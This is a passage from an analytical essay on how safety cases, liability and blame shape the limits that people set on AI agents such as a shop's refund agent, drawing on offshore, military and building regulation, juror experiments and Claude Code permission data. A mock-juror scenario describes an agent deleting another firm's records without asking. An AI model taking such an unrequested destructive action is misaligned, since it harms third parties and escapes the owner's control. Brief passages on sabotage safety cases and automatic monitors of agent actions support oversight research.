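| Events that reopen the case | A new version of the model, a new line of goods, three wrong refunds in a week's sample, or a day on which the agent reaches the £10,000 cap |

The sample size is based on the claim. At £40 each, £25,000 equals 625 wrong refunds, or one refund in 80. If the true rate were that high, a random sample of 240 would have only about a 5% chance of containing no errors, so finding none is good evidence that the rate is lower. But it is poor evidence against a fraud that nobody has tried yet, so the daily part of the claim depends on the cap and not on the agent's record.

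This safety case gives the shop no reason to choose a £100 limit over a £10 one. A case for £10 would be easier to write, and a regulator would accept it more readily. The law lets an operator refuse a precaution that costs far too much, but never requires it to take a risk worth taking. A safety case therefore protects better against lax limits than against overly cautious ones, unless the shop must also report how many customers a lower limit would leave waiting.

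### Piper Alpha and the North Sea

On 6 July 1988, condensate, a flammable liquid, leaked from a pump system on the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha and exploded. The disaster killed 167 men. Cullen's inquiry concluded that the night shift had started the pump without knowing that the day shift had removed a safety valve for maintenance. The platform had a system of written permits for such work, but the crew did not follow it properly.

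The government introduced safety cases for offshore installations in 1992, on Cullen's recommendation. Existing installations that had submitted a case could keep running without an accepted one until 30 November 1995. According to the Oil & Gas Journal, HSE accepted all 225 of these cases, many of them on the basis of promised improvements. The promises suggest that HSE could get operators to make changes without a formal refusal, although accepting every case may also be a sign of weak scrutiny.

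Operators seem to have learned something from writing the safety cases. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that the regulations improved how firms identified and controlled hazards. Some firms had never examined their operations so systematically before. Some also doubted that the benefits justified the cost, and the review mentions one or two instances in which continuing to operate might have become uneconomic. Those operators resemble the suppliers who stopped selling materials for implants, although closing an old platform may be right if making it safe costs more than its remaining oil is worth.

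The accident record is harder to interpret because, as Wilkinson points out, major disasters are too rare to give researchers much data. No later accident on a British installation has killed nearly as many people as Piper Alpha. But if a disaster of that size happened on average once every 25 years under the old rules, the chance of having none in the next 30 years would be about 30% even if nothing had improved.

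Offshore oil and gas leaks are common enough to count, and serious ones have become rarer. Liability Risk and Insurance's *HSE figures on offshore oil and gas leaks* reports 61 major or significant leaks in 2008/09, the lowest number since HSE began regulating the industry, then 85 and 73 in the next two years. *Quarterly HCR Stats 2025 Quarter 4* (2026), from the trade body Offshore Energies UK (OEUK), reports 19 such leaks in 2025, none of them major, down from 27 in 2024. OEUK's *Hydrocarbon Releases* (2026) shows four significant leaks and one major one in the first quarter of 2026.

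The North Sea also produces much less oil and gas than it did in 2008, so leaks should have fallen under almost any rules. Acheampong et al., who call the empirical evidence for the regime's benefits "scanty", tried to separate its effect from those of production, oil prices, water depth and the type of installation. But their data begin in 1995, three years after the first regulations, so they can't compare the new regime with the old one. The safety case may have contributed to the fall in leaks, but the counts alone can't show how much.

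An accepted case also doesn't guarantee that crews follow it. HSE's *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (2025) reports that the regulator still finds serious failings in how crews seal off equipment before working on it. These failings are one of the main causes of leaks, and the Piper Alpha crew made a similar mistake. At a May 2025 meeting, a union representative also reported maintenance backlogs and workers who were afraid to raise concerns (HSE minutes, 2025).

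### The Nimrod that was "safe anyway"

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod fleet, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*.

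The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years, from 2001 to 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The people involved treated the work as a form-filling exercise because they assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his conclusion that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

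Thirty years of flying was weaker evidence of safety than it must have seemed. A fleet with a 5% chance of a fatal fire each year would have about a one-in-five chance of going 30 years without one. The record was reasonable evidence that accidents were not frequent, but the safety case was meant to find the rare ones. A shop whose agent has worked for a year under a £2,000 limit without a large fraud could easily read too much into its record in the same way.

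Haddon-Cave (2017) later listed other faults in the military's safety cases, including excessive length, obscure language, routine outsourcing and too little input from the people who operated the equipment. Some of these faults would also make a case look thorough to anyone who judged it by its size. Having three organisations involved may have made matters worse, because each could be reassured by the others' work. The inquiry held BAE Systems substantially responsible and also named individuals.

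Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases" to remind authors that their task was to manage risk, not to assume safety. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases. A new name might have changed what authors looked for, but it would not have given anyone a stronger reason to report bad news about an aircraft already in service.

### Tall buildings after Grenfell

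A fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in 2017. In October 2023 the government extended safety cases to high-rise housing, as the American medical society AmSECT notes in a summary of an article on the method. A separate check, Gateway Two, requires approval from the Building Safety Regulator before building work on a tall block can begin. Like a safety case, it puts the burden on the applicant to satisfy the regulator.

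Loc (2026) reports in *Cladding remediation backlog increases 12% as approvals slow* that approvals were taking 33 weeks in autumn 2026. The number of residential buildings awaiting work on their cladding, the outer covering that spread the fire at Grenfell, had risen by 12% since January. The delays also affect blocks that need rebuilding after damage. Simmons (2026), in *Gateway Two delays drive up costs and prolong insurance claims*, describes residents spending longer in temporary housing and landlords losing more rent.

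The record was better for new homes. Construction Enquirer's *BSR turns the tide as approvals outpace new home applications* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the regulator was approving applications faster than new ones arrived and had decided on schemes for nearly 15,000 homes in 12 weeks. The delay doesn't prove that the regulator demanded too much safety. Slow approvals can also result from poor applications or a shortage of staff, and the cladding backlog may have grown because inspectors found more dangerous buildings.

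Delaying the replacement of cladding, however, is dangerous because residents go on living with the old material. Suppose new cladding removes 90% of a block's fire risk for 30 years, and a 33-week review would raise that to 92%. The wait exposes residents to extra risk equal to about 30 weeks with the old cladding. The better design spares them the equivalent of about 31 weeks, so the review is barely worthwhile. If the review raised the figure to only 91%, residents would be safer without it.

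A long review makes even less sense for an AI agent, because its settings don't last for 30 years. A shop might replace the underlying model several times in 33 weeks. If every new version reopened the safety case and approval took 33 weeks, the shop would have to keep using an old model, which might be easier to defraud, or have staff approve every refund. Neither would necessarily be safer, and customers would wait longer.

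The regulator's incentives resemble those of the employee who sets the refund limit. If it approves a building that later burns, an inquiry will examine that decision. If it takes six months too long, the delay harms thousands of residents, but few of them can trace their loss to a particular official. HSE faced a different choice offshore in the early 1990s, because refusing a safety case would have shut down a working platform. Requiring approval in advance can therefore make a regulator lenient when the activity is already running and slow when it has yet to begin.

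### Leveson's criticism and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the best-known critic of safety cases, which are arguments for why a system is safe. Her main worry in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) is confirmation bias. People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and they may stop before they find evidence to the contrary. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) observes that her objections echo Haddon-Cave's findings on the Nimrod.

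In testimony published as the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, Leveson also warned of a "Paperwork Culture", in which staff spend their time on elaborate arguments for safety and little time making the system safe. She cited the US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, as a success. The Navy had lost a submarine every two or three years on average before the programme began in 1963, and she said it had lost none since. That overlooks the *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968, though the Navy had not yet certified it under the programme.

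Wilkinson, who helped develop the offshore regime at HSE, replies that confirmation bias is why an expert regulator should challenge each case. He also thinks submarines are a poor comparison. One organisation runs a small number of similar submarines, so it can write detailed rules for all of them, whereas oil platforms differ widely and belong to many companies. For AI agents, this suggests fixed rules for widely sold products with a few standard settings, and safety cases for agents that firms assemble themselves.

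A regulator's challenge is a less complete answer than Wilkinson implies, because the regulator starts from the operator's list of hazards and usually knows the system less well than the operator does. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce. One remedy is to pay somebody to write the opposite argument. For the refund agent, a tester would have to make the strongest case that traders will lose more than £25,000, and the shop would have to answer it.

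Other engineers doubt that safety cases are especially prone to bias. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, says that some firms submit the same evidence for the same equipment under safety-case rules and under civil aviation rules, and reports no systematic difference. It does criticise a software standard for requiring too little evidence when a firm claims that an old program has proved itself in use. The Nimrod team relied on a similar belief, which suggests that the problem can arise under other systems of regulation too.

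The two sides also disagree about whether safety cases reduce accidents. Leveson wrote that some industries that use them, including offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replied that she gave no source and that North Sea data do not support her claim. Neither comparison isolates the effect of safety cases. Offshore oil could have a higher accident rate than aviation because the work is more dangerous, and North Sea figures could have fallen for many other reasons.

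Supporters of safety cases concede much of this. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, call the evidence for their value "poor" because it is mostly interviews, literature reviews and accounts of successful projects. They reject the criticism that engineers write safety cases only at the end of a project, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern. They point out that few safety methods have better evidence, so the useful question is whether a safety case does more good than something else the firm could do with the same money. For a small firm, the alternative might be a spending cap, which costs almost nothing and works whether or not anyone writes an argument for it.

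### Safety cases for AI

AI developers and governments have been adapting safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, since about 2024. Feakins and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks. The UK government's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024. Its researchers have since drafted outline arguments, for example that a model cannot carry out dangerous cyberattacks, or that outside controls would keep an untrustworthy model from doing serious harm.

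No frontier developer had published a full safety case by January 2025, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025). In October 2025, Anthropic published a similar report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 model was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage.

Feakins and colleagues criticise this work for starting too late. Developers typically test a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because they found nothing seriously wrong. Aircraft makers test their engines too, for instance by firing birds at them, but they also rely on design decisions they made years earlier to reduce the risk. A case that begins with the finished product can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a formality for approving a decision already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has suggested that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence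 instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence throughout development.

These cases mostly concern catastrophes, such as help with biological weapons, rather than a trader's £1,900. They also focus more on the model than on the permissions a deployer gives it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, first ask what the system is. For the shop, it includes the payment key, the written instructions and the staff who check refunds, none of which the developer can describe in advance. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would make developers responsible for safety cases but expresses the hope that they will also give deployers the means to test those cases in their own setting.

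Some recent proposals cover the deployer's permissions. *AI-GRACE* (2026) describes an "Agent Operating Envelope", a record of what an agent may do, which accounts it may use, how long its permission lasts, which actions need approval and what would lead the firm to withdraw permission. It requires someone in the firm to accept the remaining risk and to consider the agent's actions together, so a shop could not justify a £100 limit on each refund without asking how many refunds the agent might pay in a day. Any consent needed from the people affected is separate from the firm's authorisation.

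*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) gives a worked example of a firm that grants an agent less autonomy than it could handle. The agent reads reports and recommends equipment for use down a well, but people make every important decision because nobody can check its answers against an independent source and the firm can't undo a wrong choice once the equipment is underground. The firm may later give the agent more autonomy for small, reversible tasks. Writing down the reasons for a restriction also helps prevent excessive caution, because the firm can lift the restriction when those reasons no longer apply.

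Guidance can also favour caution without anyone having to argue for it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends giving an agent only the access it needs for its current task and requiring new authorisation for anything more. This is sensible for passwords and databases, where extra access adds risk and little benefit. It helps less in choosing between a £50 and a £100 refund limit, since staff could approve every refund and the agent doesn't strictly need either limit.

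None of these documents creates a regime like the offshore one. The shop would write the safety case, judge it and accept the risk, although its traders would bear part of the loss.

### When the argument affects the limit

A safety case can change an autonomy limit only if the people writing it are still free to choose a different one. Some offshore operators examined their hazards systematically for the first time and changed their platforms as a result. The Nimrod team was defending an aircraft that nobody expected to be grounded. A shop should therefore write its case before it connects the agent to the payment system. The people who handle refunds should help write it, because they know how customers cheat.

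The claim must also be specific enough to be proved wrong. A daily loss above £10,000 would disprove "traders will lose no more than £10,000 on any one day", but almost no fraud would disprove "the agent has appropriate safeguards". Leveson's testimony gives a reason to be just as specific about which events reopen a case, because a large share of major accidents follow a change in a system or in how people use it. Software can enforce part of this, for example by resetting the limit to £10 whenever the developer replaces the model and keeping it there until staff have repeated the tests.

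The effect of a safety case depends largely on what the shop gains from having one. Suppose courts treat the document as such strong evidence of care that the shop pays for only a quarter of the harm, whatever its limit. As in the earlier example, the shop then sets the limit at £160. The document would be like the doctor's unnecessary electrocardiogram, but more expensive. A court could avoid this by asking whether the shop's evidence supported £160 and whether its staff really checked 50 refunds a week. Psychologists have studied this kind of scrutiny, called process accountability, in experiments.

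A reviewer must be able to refuse a bad safety case and should have a reason to approve a good one promptly. Few shops will have a regulator like HSE, so the most motivated reviewers may be the traders, who would lose money if the limit were too high. They also lose sales if slow refunds drive customers away, so they have some reason to accept a sensible risk. The shop could agree with them in advance that it may move the limit between £80 and £120 as long as the weekly samples show no problems, and that anything higher needs a new case. It could then raise the limit from £100 to £110 without seeking approval.

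## Experiments on how blame is assigned and how people decide under it

In the economic models, an author's limit depends on h, the share of the harm that the author expects to bear. In real cases, a jury or a manager decides that share after the harm occurs. Psychologists can study how people assign blame by giving many of them the same story and asking whom they blame. Other experiments study how people make decisions when they know somebody will judge them.

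### Jurors who blame the AI

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* reports an experiment in which 199 American adults with university degrees acted as mock jurors. Each read two of four stories in which an AI system was involved in a $100,000 loss, which produced 398 sets of judgments. In the story closest to an AI agent at work, a restaurant owner asks an agent to fix a slow website and gives it the password to a server that also holds data from a neighbour's electronics store. The agent finds the disk full, assumes that old order records no longer matter and deletes them without asking. Most of the records belong to the electronics store.

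The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the company behind the AI, the user and the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. In the third phase the jurors learned a legal rule for turning fault into money, watched its effect on a live calculator, and divided the fault a final time.

In the first phase, 36% of jurors gave the AI some of the fault in at least one story. Once they could no longer do so, they had to assign that fault to somebody else, who would also have to pay for it. Three jurors who had started from the same division (victim 10%, company 40%, user 35%, AI 15%) each chose a different new one.

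| What the juror did with the AI's 15% | Victim | Company | User | Limit if the company sets it | Limit if the user sets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave it all to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | £129 | £148 |
| Scaled everyone up in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | £136 | £142 |
| Moved it, and some of the company's share, to the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% | £154 | £138 |

The last two columns apply the online shop's refund curves to whichever party sets the limit, assuming that it gets all the benefit and pays its share of every loss. The company in these stories both built and ran the AI, so it resembles a developer. The restaurant owner decides what the agent can reach, and so is a deployer like the shop. When blame moves from the AI to the user, the shop's share rises and the shop becomes more careful, while a developer that sets the limit becomes less careful. When blame moves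 to the victim, the two firms together pay less, so limits are laxer overall.

How often blame moved depends on the benchmark. If the company should absorb all of the AI's fault, as an employer does for its staff, then some of that fault went to someone else in 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI. But that figure includes jurors who merely scaled up the remaining shares in proportion. Only 27% went further and put extra blame on the victim or the user. The 27% figure is the better measure of how jurors think, while the 73% figure better shows how much would change under a rule that automatically assigned the AI's fault to the company.

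The effect on an average deployer is probably small, because the AI received any fault in only a quarter of judgments. If it received 20% in each of those, it would bear about 5% of the total fault. The victim's own carelessness mattered more. In the server story, jurors gave the neighbour, who had ignored two emails recommending backups, 41% of the fault on average. A trader who can't see the shop's refund limit has done nothing comparable, so a jury would have less reason to reduce what the shop owes.

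The legal rules hardly changed the findings of fault. Some jurors learned, for example, that a victim with any fault would get nothing, or that a company with 1% of the fault might have to pay for the user's share too. Only 10 of 258 judgments then crossed the threshold at which the rule took effect, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors whose rules had no such threshold. In one of the ten, the juror lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough for him to be paid, and gave almost the same reasons as before. The estimates for individual rules are too imprecise to rule out shifts of 7 to 15 percentage points, and these jurors did not deliberate together. If the result holds, jurors won't offset a legislature's choice of rule by changing their findings of fault, and guardrail authors will bear its full financial effect.

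### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human operator of an automated system often takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. This protects the technology, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, and operators shut off the emergency pumps because the reading they relied on instead was wrong. A clogged pipe had been causing trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen not to stop the reactor to deal with it. Newspapers still blamed the accident mainly on human error. Elish chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they aren't evidence of how common the pattern is.

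The mock jurors' responses partly support Elish's account. If blame always landed on the nearest human operator, the user should have taken most of the blame that the AI lost. The user's share rose in 48 of the 97 cases, but the victim's rose in 40, and allowing for proportional scaling reduces these counts to 16 and 13. Some blame moved away from the company that made the technology, as Elish would expect, but it went to the victim almost as often as to the user.

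Experiments on mixed teams support her more strongly. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four studies with about 1,800 people. Participants read about a bank's two-member lending team that had made a harmful mistake, such as rejecting applicants unfairly, with no sign of which member was at fault. In one study they gave a human employee 51 points of responsibility out of 100 when the teammate was another human and 66 when it was an AI. Across the studies the gap ranged from 7 to 14 points. It appeared even when participants imagined being the employee, though people usually try to protect themselves. They saw the AI as having less freedom to act, which seems to explain why they held the human more responsible. The researchers hadn't registered their predictions in advance, but the same result in four samples is fairly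 reassuring.

Professionals expect to be blamed when an AI system they trusted causes harm. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* thought that if a doctor trusted an AI system and a patient died, "it's still going to be the doctor" who was at fault.

The person nearest to a bad refund is usually the clerk who approved it, not the guardrail author, who set the limit months earlier. If blame falls on the clerk, the author can reduce their own risk of a reprimand by adding approval prompts, whether or not clerks catch any errors. (How well people review such prompts has to be tested on deployed agents.) The deployment may then look cautious, because a person approves every large refund, but still be lax, because the author no longer has much reason to worry about what the agent proposes. Where no one approves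 individual refunds, the author becomes the nearest person, and the tendency of jurors and managers to blame that person gives the author a reason to set a low limit.

### How jurors judge doctors who overrule an AI

Legal scholars had warned that doctors who followed unusual advice from an AI would be more likely to lose malpractice cases, because courts traditionally judge doctors by professional custom. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this prediction on 2,000 American adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* In the study's scenarios, an AI system recommends either the standard dose of chemotherapy or one five times as large. The doctor follows the advice or gives the other dose, and the patient is harmed in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

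*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024. It added Germans and German doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint.

| AI's advice and doctor's decision | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
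| Standard dose, accepted | 5.8 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.9 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.1 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.6 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.8 |

Every group judged the doctor most harshly for rejecting AI advice that matched standard practice. When the AI's advice departed from standard practice, the doctor gained little or nothing by following standard practice instead. The doctor is therefore safest doing what both recommend. Among Americans, the penalty for departing from both shrank from 1.9 points to 0.7 between the two studies, but the studies recruited through different panels and excluded many people for failing comprehension or attention checks.

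The developer's default refund limit might be the equivalent of the standard dose. If jurors judge the choice of a limit as they judge the choice of a dose, an author who keeps a common default, whether £50 or £500, is better protected from blame than one who tests the agent and changes the limit to £100.

Another series of mock trials, led by Michael Bernstein, concerns a radiologist who overlooks bleeding in a patient's brain. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that more than 1,300 people took part. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but 56% of participants sided with the patient when no AI was involved, 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. Participants were less likely to side with the patient if they were told how often the AI made errors. When the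 radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed, for instance, the share fell from a half to a third.

A radiologist who knows this has a reason to follow up every warning from the AI, including the many that are probably false. Correctly overruling a warning brings no reward, because nobody sues over it. A shop that buys a fraud detector for its refund agent is in a similar position. If a clerk pays a refund that the detector flagged, the log will contain a warning that the clerk ignored. The shop can protect itself by blocking every flagged refund, which is likely to be too cautious, or by not buying the detector, which may be too lax.

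Radiologists can reduce the penalty by reading the scan alone before seeing the AI's result. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up with 282 people, the AI again found a bleed that the radiologist missed. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result already on screen, 75% sided with the patient. That fell to 53% when the radiologist had first read the scan alone and then again with the AI. The patient suffered the same brain damage in both cases, so these jurors gave the radiologist credit for the method. They would presumably have given the same credit to a radiologist who rushed the first reading, since they could not tell the difference. An independent first reading may catch real errors in practice, but the experiment shows only that it helps the defence.

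### Answering for results and answering for method

Psychologists distinguish outcome accountability, where people answer for how things turned out, from process accountability, where they answer for how they made the decision. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research on both and found that accountability can reduce errors of judgment, have no effect on them or make them worse, depending on the conditions. According to an interview with Tetlock in Government Executive (2017), it helps only if people know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves to an audience they respect but whose opinion they don't know, and don't feel obliged to defend something they have already said or done.

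An employee who sets a refund limit seldom has these conditions. The employee usually knows what the manager thinks, and it is easy to agree. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. Given the same evidence, an employee who reports to the head of fraud prevention may therefore set a limit of £10, while one who reports to the head of customer service may set it at £2,000.

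Holding employees accountable for outcomes tends to make them cautious when the outcome managers notice is a loss. In the earlier example of a single large fraud, an employee who chooses the calibrated limit of £100 has done the job properly but has a 25% chance each year of having to explain such a fraud. A limit of £33 cuts that chance to about 3%. It also costs the shop more than £20,000 a year in net benefit, but that loss is spread over thousands of slow refunds that nobody will ask about.

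A survey by Florian Artinger, Sabrina Artinger and Gerd Gigerenzer (2019) suggests that managers often give in to this pressure. They asked 950 managers in a public administration about defensive decisions, in which a manager knows which option is best for the organisation but picks one that is safer for the manager. On average, the managers said that about a quarter of their ten most important decisions in the past year were defensive. These are self-reports and, like Studdert's survey of doctors, they can't show how much the second-best choices harmed the organisation. But the managers had little reason to exaggerate, because the admission is unflattering.

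Process accountability should help, because an employee who can show good evidence for a £100 limit is safe from blame even in the year of the fraud. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews experiments that favour it but also identifies blind spots in the research. One danger is that people learn to satisfy the reviewer. If the process is a checklist, an employee can complete it for almost any limit, as the Nimrod team completed its safety case.

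Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, distinguish the error of sticking too closely to the rules from the error of straying too far from them. Under a strict process, sticking too closely is the safer error for an employee, since nobody gets into trouble for keeping last year's limit after the agent has improved. A manager who cares only about results, and mostly about how many refunds the agent handles, makes straying too far more tempting.

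Outcome accountability did better in a long forecasting tournament. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different forms of accountability for ten months. They found that answering for outcomes had lasting benefits in an uncertain and changing environment. Unlike refund decisions, forecasting has no safe side, because a forecaster loses points for saying either 90% or 30% when the true probability is 60%. Forecasters also make many predictions, which lets luck even out. A shop could copy both features by scoring an employee on traders' losses and customers' delays together, over a year of refunds.

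### Handing the decision to somebody else

A person who fears blame can also hand the decision to someone else. Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher tested this in *Shifting the Blame* (2012), a laboratory game for four people. One player could divide 20 points equally, take nine and give nine to a partner while leaving one each for the other two, or let the partner choose between these divisions. The two recipients then had a chance to pay for a punishment. When the partner had been given the choice and chose the unfair division, the recipients punished mainly the partner, even though the first player profited just as much. Players delegated much more often when they could expect punishment.

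Defensive decisions and outcome accountability make a guardrail author cautious because the author is still responsible for the loss. Delegation makes the author less cautious because whoever acted last appears responsible. An author who can say "the agent decided" has less reason to restrict what the agent may decide. Blaming the AI deters nobody because it can't pay damages or feel punishment.

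How much people blame the user for harm an AI does seems to depend on what the user asked for. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports how people in Britain and the United States assigned blame after reading about an AI that hacks bank accounts. They gave the user 87 points of blame out of 100 when the user had told the AI to hack the accounts. The user's blame fell to 50 when the user had only asked the AI to make money and it chose hacking as the means, and was 49 when the AI chose the goal as well.

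The fall from 87 to 50 may have little to do with delegation, because the first user ordered a crime and the second didn't. Giving the AI still more freedom made no further difference, which suggests the user's intention mattered most. A user who made a harmless request still got 50 points of blame, as Elish's argument would predict. Other people in the chain made more difference. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer that had skipped its security tests, participants blamed the user less. When they described the same AI as two components, a language model that planned and a tool that acted, the user's blame in the harmless-request version fell from 50 to 28.

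These patterns of blame give guardrail authors some unhelpful incentives. Broad goals and several linked agents attract less blame than an exact instruction, although they are harder to supervise. Entering a number on a settings page is a clear, traceable decision, so an author may prefer to leave the setting blank and let the agent keep whatever access it already has. By contrast, Nyilasy's team found more blame for humans who work beside an AI, but the employee in their study shared the work with the AI rather than handing it over.

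### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment seems to have varied the liability of people who set an AI agent's permissions and measured the limits they chose. In all the studies above, participants either judged a decision after the harm or made one unrelated to an agent's permissions.

A laboratory experiment based on the refund agent could fill the gap. Each participant would choose a limit between £0 and £200 for a simulated agent, after seeing how much benefit and harm each limit brings. The participant would earn real money from the benefit, and the harm would reduce the pay of another participant, the trader. The experimenters would choose the benefit and harm curves, so they would know that the calibrated limit was £100. They would then randomly assign each participant to one of several rules, for which the economic models make definite predictions.

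| Rule for the participant | Limit that a self-interested participant should choose |
|---|---|
| Never pays for the trader's losses | £200 |
| Pays for all losses | £100 |
| Pays for all losses if the limit is above £100 | £100 |
| Pays for all losses if the limit is above a threshold drawn from £80 to £120 | £88 |
| Pays for all losses if the limit is above a threshold drawn from £20 to £180 | £107 |
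| Pays for all losses but receives a fifth of the benefit | £33 |

If participants' choices varied with a standard deviation of £40, about 175 people under each rule would be enough to tell an average of £88 from one of £100. Two further groups would each answer to a manager who could cut their pay. One manager would see only the trader's losses, and the other would also see how long customers waited. The experimenters could also sell an approval step that participants knew caught almost nothing. Anyone who bought it would be paying for protection from blame, as Shavell's doctor does with the electrocardiogram.

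A companion study could use the story of the deleted server data to measure how blame depends on the limit. Jurors would read that the restaurant owner chose to give the agent full access, left the developer's default in place, or clicked "approve" on a prompt before the deletion. The neighbour's loss would be the same in every version. The experimenters could show these verdicts to a new group of authors and see whether they changed their limits.

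Participants in such an experiment would risk only a few pounds, which can't reproduce the fear of losing a job. Those who configure agents for a living would at least bring their work habits with them. A firm with many teams could run a more realistic test by having managers review some teams, chosen at random, on losses alone and the rest on both losses and delays.

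## Deployed agents: permission data and incident reports

Firms that sell AI agents can see which permissions their users give. The AI developer Anthropic has published detailed figures for Claude Code, its coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Nobody varied the liability of the people who chose these permissions, and California did not sue OpenAI over its agents' conduct until November 2026, after Anthropic had gathered the figures. The figures can therefore show how people set limits under the blame they already faced, but not how they would respond to more or less blame.

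### How people answer permission prompts

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked by default for approval before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). If 5 in every 1,000 prompts concerned a dangerous command, a careful user who rejected only those five would approve even more, 99.5%.

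Users are much more critical of plans than of permission prompts. They reject 39% of Claude Code's proposals for how to do a task. A plan arrives once, in ordinary language, before any work depends on it, whereas a permission prompt interrupts the work and may show a command the user can't easily read. People often reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so 39% isn't the share of permission prompts they should refuse. But they evidently will say no when they understand the question and have an opinion about it.

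The settings files are more informative because they record users' decisions to stop being asked for permission. An allow-rule lets a type of command run without a prompt. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had made one by hand for shell commands, which give direct control of the computer. About 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers almost the same permission, since a program can do nearly anything a shell command can. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all prompts switched off.

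Some of these limits may be sensible. A programmer working on a disposable copy of a project loses little if the agent deletes it. The figures don't distinguish that programmer from one whose computer holds the credentials for a firm's live database.

General carelessness doesn't explain the pattern either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 software developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, possibly because colleagues read the code later while few people ever look at the commands. Respondents who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved without close review more often than those who didn't. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests, but the result gives little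 support to the idea that bad news alone makes people careful.

Wu and colleagues describe a survey in which Choudhuri and colleagues asked 448 Microsoft developers how much autonomy they would accept from AI in different tasks. The developers accepted less where they were responsible for the outcome. This is the closest survey evidence on the effect of blame, and it fits the prediction that people who expect blame set lower limits on AI's autonomy. However, the developers reported what they would accept, not what they did.

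### The test with 1,053 people

To find out how well people review prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of one ordinary prompt, and the research firm recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automatic check, a separate AI model that examines an agent's actions before they take effect.

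The testers rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automatic check blocked 89%. Anthropic's totals also reveal how far the two overlapped.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring a tester's approval after the automatic check would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. A guardrail author who adds this step would gain little more than a record of human approval.

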